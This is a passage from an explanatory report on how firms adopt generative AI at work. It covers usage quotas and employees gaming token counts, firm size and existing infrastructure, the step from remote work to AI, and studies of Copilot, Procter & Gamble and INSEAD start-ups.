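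Frequent AI users who saw no clear strategy also reported more burnout. Makridis found this pattern when comparing the same people before and after they changed employer, and a clear strategy offset most of the difference. People choose their new employers, so this was not an experiment.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two AI programming agents to its own engineers in early 2026. Engineers whose direct manager used one of them, Copilot CLI, had 82% higher odds of trying it. Odds are the ratio of those who do something to those who don't, so if 20% of engineers would otherwise have tried the tool, 82% higher odds means about 31% would. The odds of continuing to use it were only 22% higher. This suggests that a manager's example helps mostly with the first attempt, and that people then continue if the tool suits their work.

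Engineers were also more likely to try Copilot CLI if colleagues who regularly reviewed their code were using it. Colleagues on the same project do similar work, so they might have taken up the same tool without influencing each other.

### Reviews and leaderboards

Some employers have begun to measure individual use as well as encourage it. They usually count tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, by which AI companies measure and bill use. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by tokens (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or around 700 million per worker. No one could read that much, so most of it was presumably AI agents processing code.

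Employees soon found ways to inflate their usage figures. Roytburg reports that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that developers at Microsoft and Salesforce also deliberately wasted tokens. The practice became common enough to get a name, tokenmaxxing. Amazon and Meta later dropped their leaderboards, and Fortune (2026) quotes an Amazon executive asking staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

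Chinese firms have set targets for output made with AI. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article from a Chinese business website, describes an internet company in Shenzhen whose programmers had to produce more than 80% of their code with AI or their quarterly ratings would suffer. The programmers regularly sent the counting system's developers screenshots to complain that it had recorded AI-written code as handwritten. At another company, designers had to make more than 40% of their images with AI. Their workload doubled because they often had to generate dozens of images to get a usable one.

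Heavy use is also expensive. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were all capping their employees' use by June. Some employers still required a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms in November, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

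Managers who favour high use can point to Meta's chief technology officer, who said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. But an average engineer who uses as many tokens may just be wasting them, and a ranking by token use would not show the difference.

Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reports that in performance reviews at the cybersecurity company Mimecast, managers consider how employees use AI but give no credit for how much they use it or how much time it saves. Bonuses depend partly on the whole company's results, which each employee can do little to change. These rules remove the reason to run up a token count, but managers also receive regular reports on each person's AI use, so cautious employees may still try to look busy with it.

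All this evidence comes from press reports, which show that gaming happens. But journalists hear about the most striking cases, and nobody can tell from their reports how much of the recorded use is real.

### A quota at a medical-device company

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) could measure the gaming directly because they had the full text of every query that employees at one company sent. The company makes medical devices in China and has around 9,000 employees. On 1 March 2025 it gave its roughly 5,000 non-production staff an AI assistant built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and adapted to the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The assistant was useful for some jobs, such as preparing for a hospital visit, which took a salesperson about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand.

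By the end of the month, only 14.8% of staff had tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees received a warning the first time they missed the quota and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it again.

The share of employees who had used the assistant at least once rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June, so four in ten had still not sent a query after three months under threat of a fine. The quota probably caused most of the increase, because the jump began as soon as the quota did. But the company imposed the quota everywhere at once, so there is no group of employees without one to compare with.

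Among those who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% sent no more than 220. There would be no reason for so many people to stop at 200 if they asked questions only when they needed answers. Use also rose at the end of the month, when each of the last few days accounted for 7% to 8% of that month's queries, compared with about 3% for an ordinary working day early in the month. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of all queries as repeated, personal or off-task. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched one the same person had already sent that month, so a query with one word changed would not have counted as repeated.

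After three months, branches reported that staff found the quota too demanding, and headquarters halved it to 100. The table compares how staff behaved under the two quotas.

| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who sent exactly the required number | 12% | 11% |
| Users who exceeded it by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated, personal or off-task | 31% | 18% |

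A simple comparison like this can mislead because other things changed over the same months. For example, the novelty may have worn off, or staff may have become better at using the assistant. Headquarters had announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, which helped the researchers because branches responded differently. Some told their staff at once, while others took the memo as a suggestion or waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 kept the old quota all year.

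The researchers could therefore compare branches on different quotas in the same month. Suppose employees in two branches each send 100 queries on average in June. One branch lowers its quota in July, and its average falls to 78. The other keeps the old quota, and its average rises to 107. The estimated effect of the lower quota is

(78 − 100) − (107 − 100) = −29.

Subtracting the second branch's change removes whatever affected both branches, such as a busy season. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the lower quota, the first branch would have changed in the same way as the second.

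That assumption has good support. Use and sales had moved in parallel before the switch, and neither a branch's staff nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch. In branches that had not switched, many people kept sending about 200 queries, so news of the lower quota does not seem to have changed their behaviour. The branches that acted quickly on the memo may still have been better run, and may have improved something else at the same time.

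The lower quota reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or about 30%. Repeated, personal and off-task queries made up 26.0 of that drop, or 90%. Useful queries fell by 2.7, with a margin of error from a fall of about 12 to a rise of about 6. The fall in useful queries was larger when Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend, so the high quota may also have supported some useful work. But queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5.

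Sales also rose by 7% among the salespeople, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see. This estimate covers more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, and its margin of error runs from about 1% to 13%. The time saved is unlikely to explain much of the rise. If each pointless query took two minutes, 26 fewer a month would save 52 minutes, or about 0.5% of working time. The end-of-month rush to meet the quota may have got in the way of closing sales, or staff may have used the assistant better once they stopped filling a quota, but the data cannot separate these explanations. It seems safer to conclude that halving the quota did not hurt sales than to expect a 7% gain elsewhere.

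### Why targets for use draw effort away from results

The quota shows a general problem with rewarding what is easy to count. Employers want good results, but many results are hard to measure or to credit to one person, so an employer can end up rewarding an easily counted input instead, such as queries. Staff then put effort into whatever raises the count, useful or not, and some of that effort comes out of work that nobody counts. Gong and colleagues trace the argument to Steven Kerr, who wrote in 1975 about the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, and to an economic model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. Under that model, a weak incentive can be better than a strong one when important parts of a job are hard to measure.

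An employee with 70 real questions for the assistant each month would need 130 pointless ones to meet a quota of 200, 30 to meet a quota of 100, and none to meet a quota of 50. At the medical-device company, average pay was about 10,000 yuan a month, or roughly 60 yuan an hour. If a pointless query takes one minute, 130 of them cost about 130 yuan of the employee's time, which is less than the fine of 200 yuan. At two minutes each, they cost about 260 yuan, and paying the fine makes more sense. This may partly explain why some staff gamed the quota and others ignored it.

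A quota can also get people to try a tool they would otherwise ignore. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, says most people won't try something new without an incentive. The quota may not need to be very high, since first use of the assistant rose for a short time when branches switched to the lower one. A moderate target for first use may be worth setting even if some people game it. But the right level is hard to know in advance, and Gong and colleagues do not claim that 100 was the best number. A firm can at least start with a target and check what people send, which this company's headquarters could have done but did not.

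Some of the usual measures of AI use are easier to inflate than others. Seats, meaning licences, are the easiest for managers to inflate, because they can buy more whether or not anyone uses them. Prompts take an employee some time to send, which limits how many pointless ones they will write. Tokens are easier to inflate than prompts, because an employee can leave an AI agent running all night at the employer's expense. A token count also penalises efficiency, since someone who solves a problem with one short, well-aimed request scores lower than someone who needs twenty long ones.

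These counts are still useful for spotting departments where a tool has gone unused, as long as nobody's reputation or pay depends on them, which is hard to ensure. Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they suspected managers were watching anyway.

### Compulsory use for a particular task

Compulsion can work better when it applies to a particular task. Cao, Hu and colleagues, in *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, studied sales staff at a large online education company in China whose job included choosing a teacher for each prospective student's trial class. An algorithm could make the choice, but the staff used it for only about 20% of students, mostly those who seemed unlikely to sign up.

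CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes an experiment in which a company divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an algorithm, another could not use it, and the third could choose. The algorithm did about as well as the salespeople at turning prospective students into customers, and saved them work. Compulsory use raised later voluntary use by 15.8 percentage points. People whose results had improved most during the experiment used the algorithm more afterwards, and gave it more of the promising students. Habit alone would not explain why later use depended on results.

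The salespeople could not comply by running pointless queries, because every use of the algorithm matched a real student with a teacher. They also learned from complying, because they saw how many of their students signed up. But the experiment took place in 2019, and the algorithm did one narrow job whose results appeared within weeks. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't come with a list of cases to use it on, so an employer who wants to copy this approach first has to find a task where the tool clearly applies.

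## What a firm already has, and how that shapes uptake

Two firms can pay the same price for the same chatbot and encourage their staff equally, yet have very different levels of use. Suppose two housing associations with 200 staff each buy licences at $20 a month per person, or $48,000 a year. One keeps its tenancy and repair records in a single database and needs another $20,000 to connect the chatbot to them. The other has half its repair records on paper and nobody who can link one program to another. It would have to spend $150,000 on scanning, software and a technician before staff could use the chatbot to check whether a tenant had already reported a leak. If the tool saves each association $100,000 of work in its first year, that covers the first association's $68,000 in costs but only about half of the second's $198,000.

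The better-prepared association did not build its database for AI, and probably wanted faster repairs. But that spending has made adopting AI cheaper, and a firm's size, skills, software and working habits can do the same. So the real cost of a tool can differ a good deal between firms that pay the same price for it.

### Who buys ChatGPT Enterprise

The most detailed evidence on what buyers already had comes from *How Organizations Use AI*, which matches ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, with usage up to March 2026, to the financial reports of American listed companies. Three OpenAI employees wrote it with two business school professors whom OpenAI paid as contractors. OpenAI presumably wants its customers to look successful, but only people with access to its records could have done this work.

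In 2024 the median adopter had revenue of $2,275 million, compared with $210 million for the median non-adopter. The median adopter also had about seven times as many employees (2,934 against 424) and spent about eleven times as much on research and development. The data cover only purchases from OpenAI, so some non-adopters may use Claude or Gemini.

Size mattered within industries too. Companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 11.3 points more likely. The data include only a random sample of adopters, to protect commercial information, so the real differences are presumably larger. One reason may be that some costs of adopting hardly depend on size. For example, a lawyer takes about as long to check a contract for 500 people as one for 50,000.

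The researchers also asked whether past spending predicted adoption. They looked at selling, general and administrative expenses, an accounting category that covers much of what a company spends on running itself, including management, marketing and staff training. To turn yearly spending into a stock of organisational know-how, they assumed that a fifth of it wears out each year:

K(this year) = 0.8 × K(last year) + this year's spending

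If the stock loses 20% of its value each year, a company that spends $10,000 per employee every year ends up with a stock of $50,000 per employee, because the yearly loss then equals the new spending. The research figure uses the same method with a yearly loss of 15%, and the software figure comes from company accounts. All three figures are for 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot have caused the spending.

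All three predicted adoption. For organisational spending, the estimate was 0.020 for each unit of the logarithm, so doubling the stock per employee went with an increase of

0.020 × ln(2) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points, in the chance of adopting. That is sizeable when adopters make up only 3% or 4% of the companies in the sample.

Technology companies might drive this result, since they spend heavily on research and software and would probably buy AI early anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation without the technology sector and the other sectors that do most research. The table gives both sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

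| Spending built up by 2021, per employee | All companies | Without technology and research-heavy sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.010 (0.007) |
| Research and development | 0.004 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Software | 0.008 (0.003) | 0.006 (0.006) |

Only the estimate for research remains statistically significant. The estimate for organisational spending halved, so technology and research-heavy companies account for a good part of it. The software estimate barely moved, but its standard error doubled because the sample shrank from 1,076 observations to 477, so the loss of significance doesn't show that software is unimportant in other companies. The link with company size held up comfortably in the same test.

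None of this proves that past spending causes adoption. Well-run companies may both invest more and buy AI sooner.

### Use after the purchase

Large companies are more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but they send fewer messages and generate less text per employee. This is because a smaller share of their staff uses the tool in a given week. The staff who do use it send about as many messages each as users in smaller companies.

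A large company's use per head may be low simply because only some of its employees have the tool. A company with 50,000 employees can start by giving ChatGPT to one division of 2,000, but its use per head is still averaged over all 50,000. In that case, the low average is weak evidence of how well the tool suits that division.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose sevenfold. Among firms that had already adopted it by June 2025, the amount rose about fourfold. If the June 2025 total was 1, these firms added about 3 of the 6 extra units and new customers added the rest, so about half the growth came from increased use inside firms that already had the tool.

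That is a striking rate of spread within firms, but text is an imperfect measure of it because a newer model may write longer answers. Growth also sped up in early 2026 at all customers at once, whether they had adopted two years or a few months before. A better product might explain that, but gradual learning inside each firm would not.

Among ChatGPT users, early-career staff sent the most messages, eight or nine more a week than the average user in the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. Early-career staff may already have had the habit when they joined, or their jobs may involve more of the writing and looking-up that ChatGPT is good for. They made up about 7% of users at the average firm. The researchers did not know how many early-career staff each firm employed, so they could not work out what share of them used it.

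### From remote work to generative AI

If earlier investments make AI cheaper to adopt, a firm that had to invest for an unrelated reason should take up AI sooner. Schubert (2026) tested this in *Organizational Technology Ladders* using the shift to remote work during the pandemic. From a database of nearly all American online job adverts, he calculated the share of each firm's adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and most of 2022, and the share that mentioned generative AI skills or tools in the year to September 2024.

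Simply comparing AI use at firms with and without remote work would mislead, because many jobs that people can do from home also suit AI, and some firms are keen on anything new. Schubert therefore used competition for staff as an instrument, meaning something that pushes some firms towards remote work but has no other connection with their use of AI. For example, two insurers might have the same kinds of jobs but hire in different places. One hires in a city full of banks and software companies, where workers can easily find a job they can do from home, so it has to offer remote work to keep its staff. The other hires in a town of factories and hospitals and feels less pressure to offer it.

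The instrument multiplies the share of jobs in the firm's local labour markets that people could do from home by the same share at the firm itself, both measured in 2019. If the figure is 50% in the city, 30% in the town and 80% at both insurers, the instrument is

0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 and 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24.

Schubert also controlled for each of the two shares separately, so the estimate relies on their combination. It depends on competition for staff pushing an insurer towards remote work more than it pushes a restaurant chain in the same city.

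He found that a remote share 10 percentage points higher raised the share of adverts mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points, or by 0.7 points when he compared occupations within the same firm. These effects are very large, since the average firm mentioned generative AI in only about 0.1% of its adverts. The chance that a firm mentioned it at all, which was 3.6%, rose by about 0.9 points.

The instrument may pick out big cities, where firms might take up AI early for other reasons. Schubert tried a second instrument that replaced competition for staff with average commuting time, since people with long journeys want remote work more. It gave similar but less precise results, though it is not fully independent of the first because long commutes and office jobs tend to occur in the same cities. Stronger support comes from the result holding when he compared firms within the same metropolitan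 area, and when he left out San Jose, San Francisco and Seattle. Leaving out technology firms halved the effect between firms but hardly changed the one between occupations within a firm.

Schubert's explanation is that firms can reuse part of what they built for remote work. In a simplified form of his model, the cost of implementing AI is

c = S − ω(K + R),

where S is the digital capability that AI requires, K is what the firm had before the pandemic, R is what remote work added, and ω is the share it can reuse. With S = 100, K = 40 and ω = 0.5, the cost is 80 for a firm that added nothing and 65 for one that added 30.

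Schubert looked at earnings calls, in which executives talk to investors, to see what firms reuse. Executives mentioned data infrastructure in more than a quarter of the calls that discussed investment in remote work, cloud and remote access in 16%, and security in 12%. Where firms reported using generative AI, executives credited systems they already had: data infrastructure in 44% of calls, cloud systems in 29%, and security and compliance systems in 17%. This makes sense because, before staff could work from home, a firm had to put its files where they could reach them and decide who could open which. An AI tool that answers questions from the firm's documents needs the same things. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the calls and Schubert checked only samples by hand.

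This explanation fits less well with another of Schubert's findings, that the effect of remote work was more than twice as large at firms that later required staff to come into the office. He suggests that these firms found remote teams hard to coordinate and turned to AI partly to automate the work. That is possible, but he counted any required minimum of office days as a mandate, so the group includes ordinary hybrid employers.

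Job adverts show what a firm plans officially. They would miss a caseworker who started using ChatGPT without telling anyone.

### Equally exposed jobs, unequal use

Firms also differ in how much their staff can do with a tool. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, reports that 12% used generative AI at work in 2024. The share was 1.5% in the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth, so about three quarters of the people whose work suited AI best were not using it.

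Henseke compared people in the same occupation to see whose AI use rose most with exposure. AI use is higher in occupations that are more exposed to AI, and so is the lead of people with a degree over colleagues without one. That lead is 2.7 percentage points larger in an occupation that is one standard deviation more exposed than another.

Having a say in the workplace also made a difference. Henseke measured this by how often people were consulted before objectives were set, helped to improve work processes, influenced important decisions and could apply their own ideas. It still mattered after allowing for education, training and the kind of tasks people did. Freedom to choose the order and speed of one's own tasks did not, and neither did working at a large site.

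Training may well matter, though the evidence for it is less clear. On its own, it strengthened the link between exposure and use by 4 points. With all the other factors included, the estimate fell to 2.7, the same as for a degree, but it was less precise and just missed statistical significance. A comparison of 35 countries also suggests that training matters. The best predictor of how strongly exposure turned into use was the share of workers who used a computer nearly all the time, and the next best was the share who had received any training in the past year. National output per worker made no difference once Henseke allowed for computer use. With so few countries, these are rough correlations.

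Most of the training was not about AI, which may explain why it seems to matter more here than in the survey by Bick and colleagues. But Henseke did not measure whether firms encouraged staff to use AI, so the firms that consult their staff may simply be the ones that encourage it. The result about influence also fits poorly with the ChatGPT records, because the junior staff who use the tool most usually have the least say in how their employer organises the work.

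### When AI fits the old routine too well

A good fit with existing work can speed up the spread of AI and also limit what it changes. An insurer whose claims are all in one digital system could connect an AI agent to that system and redesign how it settles small claims, or it could give each clerk a chatbot to improve the letters they already write. The chatbot would probably spread faster because nobody would have to change anything else. The textile mill at Taftville electrified in a similar way, using one motor to turn the old shafts.

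So far, most use seems closer to the letters. Henseke found that workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to take up AI. To allow for this, Henseke grouped computer users by occupation and country and used an instrument that combined an occupation's exposure with AI use in the rest of the country's workforce. The estimated effect on tasks then disappeared, though the margins of error are wide enough that there could still be a moderate effect. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024.

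More recent British figures look similar. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to the law firm CMS's summary of official statistics. The average number of AI technologies per user firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and 10% of these firms used AI extensively. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, concludes that AI has probably not transformed most of the firms that use it. It also warns that the number of technologies is an imperfect measure, because a law firm has little use for robots but may do a great deal with a language model alone.

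Large American companies are not obviously further along. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) classified companies in the index by their annual reports to the financial regulator, in which false statements are illegal. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business processes, and another 10% used it to produce goods or services. Two thirds of the first group were technology companies. The method probably misses some companies that use AI a lot but write little about it.

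### Do large firms keep their lead?

*How Organizations Use AI* and Schubert both warn that early advantages could compound. If large, well-organised firms adopt first and learn from it, each further step becomes easier for them, and they pull further ahead of other firms. The opposing argument is that an AI subscription costs so little and needs so little equipment that small firms can catch up quickly.

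JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments to AI services by 4.6 million American small businesses that bank with Chase. Businesses that first bought AI in 2019 started at about $50 a month, while those that first bought it in 2024 started at about $20. The share that had ever paid for AI rose from 5.2% in 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025, not counting those that used only free tools.

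The bank also reports that businesses founded in 2025 took about six months to reach 10% adoption, while those founded in 2019 took 77 months. But counting from the middle of each founding year, all the groups from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% between about June 2025 and January 2026, so the difference mainly reflects changes in the tools rather than in the firms. For businesses this small, six more years in business seem to have done almost nothing to prepare them for AI, which supports the argument that small firms can catch up.

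JPMorganChase sees signs that early adopters of AI have a lasting lead in spending. Firms that adopted it in 2019 increased their monthly spending from $50 to about $90 by 2025, while those that adopted it in 2024 went from $20 to $29. The bank describes the newcomers' path as flatter, but their monthly spending rose by $9 in about a year, compared with an average of less than $7 a year for the 2019 adopters. The 2019 adopters do spend three times as much, partly because they began with expensive specialised software.

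Its comparison of businesses with and without employees is also ambiguous. In January 2023, 9.6% of those with employees had paid for AI, compared with 4% of those without. By December 2025 the figures were 26.1% and 15.3%. The gap grew from 5.6 to 10.8 percentage points, but the odds of having adopted were 2.5 times as high for employers at the start and only 2.0 times as high at the end. If adoption follows a logistic curve at the same speed in two groups, the ratio of their odds stays constant, so the fall in this ratio means businesses without employees were catching up. Businesses with employees were still ahead at the same level of revenue, so their advantage is probably related to having staff, and not only to having more money.

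Official surveys seemed to show small firms catching up with large ones in AI use. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025), from the US government's small-business agency, reported that use at firms with fewer than 250 employees rose from 6.3% to 8.8% in six months. Part of the narrowing came from a fall in use at large firms, as the NWI Times, an Indiana newspaper, pointed out, but later Census survey rounds showed that the fall did not last. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, large firms are more than twice as likely to use AI as firms in general, according to Gibson's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

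Size seems to matter less where every firm already has the skills and equipment. In *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), 93% of respondents at small firms used AI to generate code at least weekly, compared with 31% to 50% at firms with 1,000 or more employees, though one of the large-firm groups had only 29 respondents. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) surveyed 204 people and found the lowest use, 63%, in organisations with up to ten people. However, it counted any use, and the German figure for small firms excludes organisations that small. Large software companies may also have stricter rules about their code.

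Large firms therefore probably won't keep their lead in uses that need only a subscription, such as drafting letters or writing code. They are likely to keep it longer where AI has to work with a firm's own records, because the $20 subscription does not include a database or someone to maintain it. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox*, which covers American business owners with fewer than ten employees, finds that those with little digital infrastructure are among the least likely to adopt AI, although they might gain the most. Some startups avoid the problem by building their work around AI from the start, but a plumber with twenty years of customer records in notebooks would have to type them in first.

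## Rearranging work so that saved time becomes output

A firm with good data, skilled staff and plenty of AI licences may still produce no more than before. Its staff finish some tasks faster, but most products and services need work from several people, and time saved by one person is often of little use to the next.

### Why faster tasks need not make a faster firm

Suppose the housing association spends 10 hours of staff time on a typical complaint. Drafting letters takes 2 of them, and the rest goes on reading the file, inspecting the home, booking the repair and checking the result. If a chatbot halves the drafting time, the complaint takes 9 hours, which is a saving of 10%. More generally, if a step takes up a share s of the total time and a tool makes it k times as fast, the total falls to

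1 − s + s/k

of what it was. With s = 0.2 and k = 2, that is 0.9. A tool that wrote every letter instantly would still leave 0.8, so no chatbot can save more than 20% here unless it also helps with the inspections or the repairs. Even the 10% is a maximum. If caseworkers spend half an hour per complaint checking what the chatbot wrote, the saving drops to 5%.

The number of complaints the association can close in a week depends on its slowest step. Suppose the caseworkers can prepare 50 a week, and the one manager who has to approve every settlement can also get through 50. With the chatbot, the caseworkers can prepare

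50 / 0.9 ≈ 56,

but the manager still approves 50, so the association closes 50. The other six wait in the manager's inbox, and a week later there are twelve. If the chatbot writes longer letters and the manager slows to 45 a week, the association closes fewer complaints than before, although every caseworker is working faster.

The association could remove this bottleneck by letting caseworkers settle small claims without approval. This needs no software, but it changes who is responsible for mistakes, so someone senior has to agree to it.

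Sometimes demand limits output. Tenants will not report more leaks just because the association answers its letters faster, so the association gains from the hours the chatbot saves only if it finds another use for them. That is hard when the hours come in small pieces. If a hundred people each save an hour and a half a week, they free up nearly as much time as four full-time jobs, but it is spread too thinly to give any of them a free day.

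### Habits that one person can change

Email and meetings both take up a lot of office time, but people can change how they handle email without asking anyone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a randomised trial that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft. The firms recruited 7,137 staff who relied on Microsoft's office programs, and a lottery gave half of them Copilot for six months. Copilot could summarise long email threads, draft replies and take notes in video meetings. The researchers had logs of how people used the programs but could not see what people wrote.

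The November 2025 revision of *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* reports that 80% of those with a licence used Copilot in the second half of the trial, and these users spent two hours less on email each week. Staff had spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial, so users saved about a sixth of that time, or 5% of a 40-hour week. They also worked less outside regular hours. The amount and mix of their work did not detectably change.

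A version from May 2025 contains a larger figure, a saving of 3.6 hours or 31% for regular users, meaning people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The average saving among everyone with a licence was only 1.3 hours. To get from one to the other, the researchers divided the average by the share of people whom the licence had turned into regular users, which must have been about 36%:

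1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6.

This assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved nothing. If they saved a little, the regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

The logs may also overstate the saving, because they count gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages as email time. Someone who opens a message every ten minutes for an hour appears to have spent the whole hour on email. People with Copilot bunched their email into fewer sessions, which would have reduced the measured time even if they read and wrote at the same speed.

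Staff used Copilot most often in video meetings but spent no less time in them. Meetings took 5.2 hours a week before the trial, and people with a licence spent about five minutes more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time in recurring meetings did not change either. People became slightly more likely to join late or leave early, which they could decide for themselves. They completed no more documents than before. Documents they wrote with colleagues were finished sooner, possibly because Copilot helped them keep up with other people's edits.

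Dillon and colleagues think coordination mainly explains the difference between email and meetings. People can change how they answer their own messages, but a team has to agree before it can shorten a meeting. They also consider whether people held as many meetings as before because they had plenty of uses for better ones. In that case, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but they hardly did.

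The trial could not test the coordination explanation directly. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, so the typical participant had one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers found no significant differences between people with more such colleagues and people with fewer. But even in the half with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had a licence, which is hardly enough for a team to redesign its meetings around the tool.

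One hint that colleagues matter is that people used Copilot mostly for email at firms where use was low, but more often in meetings at firms where use was high. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, although all the firms had signed up early for the tool. The firm a person worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for that person's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents.

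Workers kept part of the saved time, spending about 18 minutes less per week on email outside regular hours. The rest may have gone into work that Microsoft's programs don't record, such as visiting a client. Dillon and colleagues also cite Danish research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or working hours despite widespread use. Workers can therefore have good reasons to like a tool that doesn't improve the firm's results.

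### Crossing the line between departments

Many meetings take place because departments know different things. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether AI could supply some of what a colleague from another department would bring. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a working day developing solutions to real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators judged the results, and the best proposals went to the heads of the business units.

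People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI wrote more balanced proposals whatever their background.

If this holds up in daily work, one person could write a first proposal that used to take two, and the company would no longer have to find a day when both were free. But the proposal would still have to go through testing, approval and manufacturing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped people come up with better ideas but did little to help them choose the best ones. If ten times as many employees start writing good proposals, the managers who choose between them will probably become the bottleneck.

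A balanced proposal may still be wrong. A chemist who asks AI for a sales plan may not notice that the suggested price is too high, but a colleague from sales probably would. The pairs also worked for only a day, and colleagues who have known each other for years might do better than one person with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which teams performed worse with an AI member, even though the AI did its own task better than a person did.

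The experiment provides little evidence about what a company does next. Procter & Gamble kept its departments during the one-day trial, and nobody had to decide whether a product team still needs a member from each. Someone with authority would have to make that decision, and the people whose expertise had become less scarce might well oppose it.

### Finding where AI is worth using

Procter & Gamble had picked the task for its staff in advance. A firm that just hands out a chatbot leaves each person to look for uses in their own job. The caseworker discovers that it writes good letters, but nobody asks whether the association needs to approve every settlement, because each person is looking only at their own work. *Mapping AI into Production*, a March 2026 working paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, argues that the mapping problem is hard because people look close to what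 they already do, while much of the value lies in changing several connected steps together.

They tested the idea on 515 young companies in a start-up programme run by the business school INSEAD. According to *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, a summary of the full paper, just over half had already launched a product and about a third had revenue. All received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and software, and three hours of technical training a week. A lottery then assigned 255 firms to additional workshops on AI and 260 to workshops of the same length on general topics such as finding customers.

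The AI workshops consisted of case studies of companies that had rearranged their work around AI, and taught no technical skills. Gamma had shortened product development so much that one product manager could release new features without a team of engineers. Ryz Labs built several prototypes at once. FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments. Ranger, a software-testing company, had built tools it could reuse across clients.

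The researchers followed the firms for about ten weeks through weekly reports, and fewer than 2% dropped out. Reviewers checked each reported use of AI and removed duplicates. *Mapping AI into Production* gives the main results as differences between the two groups. The table also shows how the researchers classified each outcome when they registered the experiment (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*). Researchers register their main outcomes in advance so that they can't choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

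| Outcome | Firms that saw the case studies | Status when registered |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 44% more | Main outcome |
| Paying customers | 18% more likely to win them | Part of a main outcome |
| Survival after six months | Too early to know in March 2026 | Main outcome |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high | Secondary |
| Outside capital wanted | 39.5% less | Secondary |
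| Demand for staff | No change | Secondary |

The 44% is 2.7 extra uses, so the other firms must have found about six. Both groups used AI about as much for research, writing and drafting sales messages. Most of the additional uses were in product development, strategy and automating whole processes. The additional tasks were also internal, such as building the product or modelling the firm's finances. Firms in the AI workshops did not talk to more customers or pitch to more investors. As in the Copilot trial, people did more of the work they controlled themselves, but work that depended on other people's schedules did not increase.

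The revenue figure is the most striking and the easiest to misread, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, if nine firms in a group of ten earn $1,000 each and the tenth earns $11,000, the group earns $20,000. If nine firms in a second group also earn $1,000 each but the tenth earns $29,000, that group earns $38,000. The second group has 1.9 times the revenue, although nine of its ten firms did no better. The real gains were less concentrated, since firms lower down gained too, but a typical firm should not expect to double its revenue.

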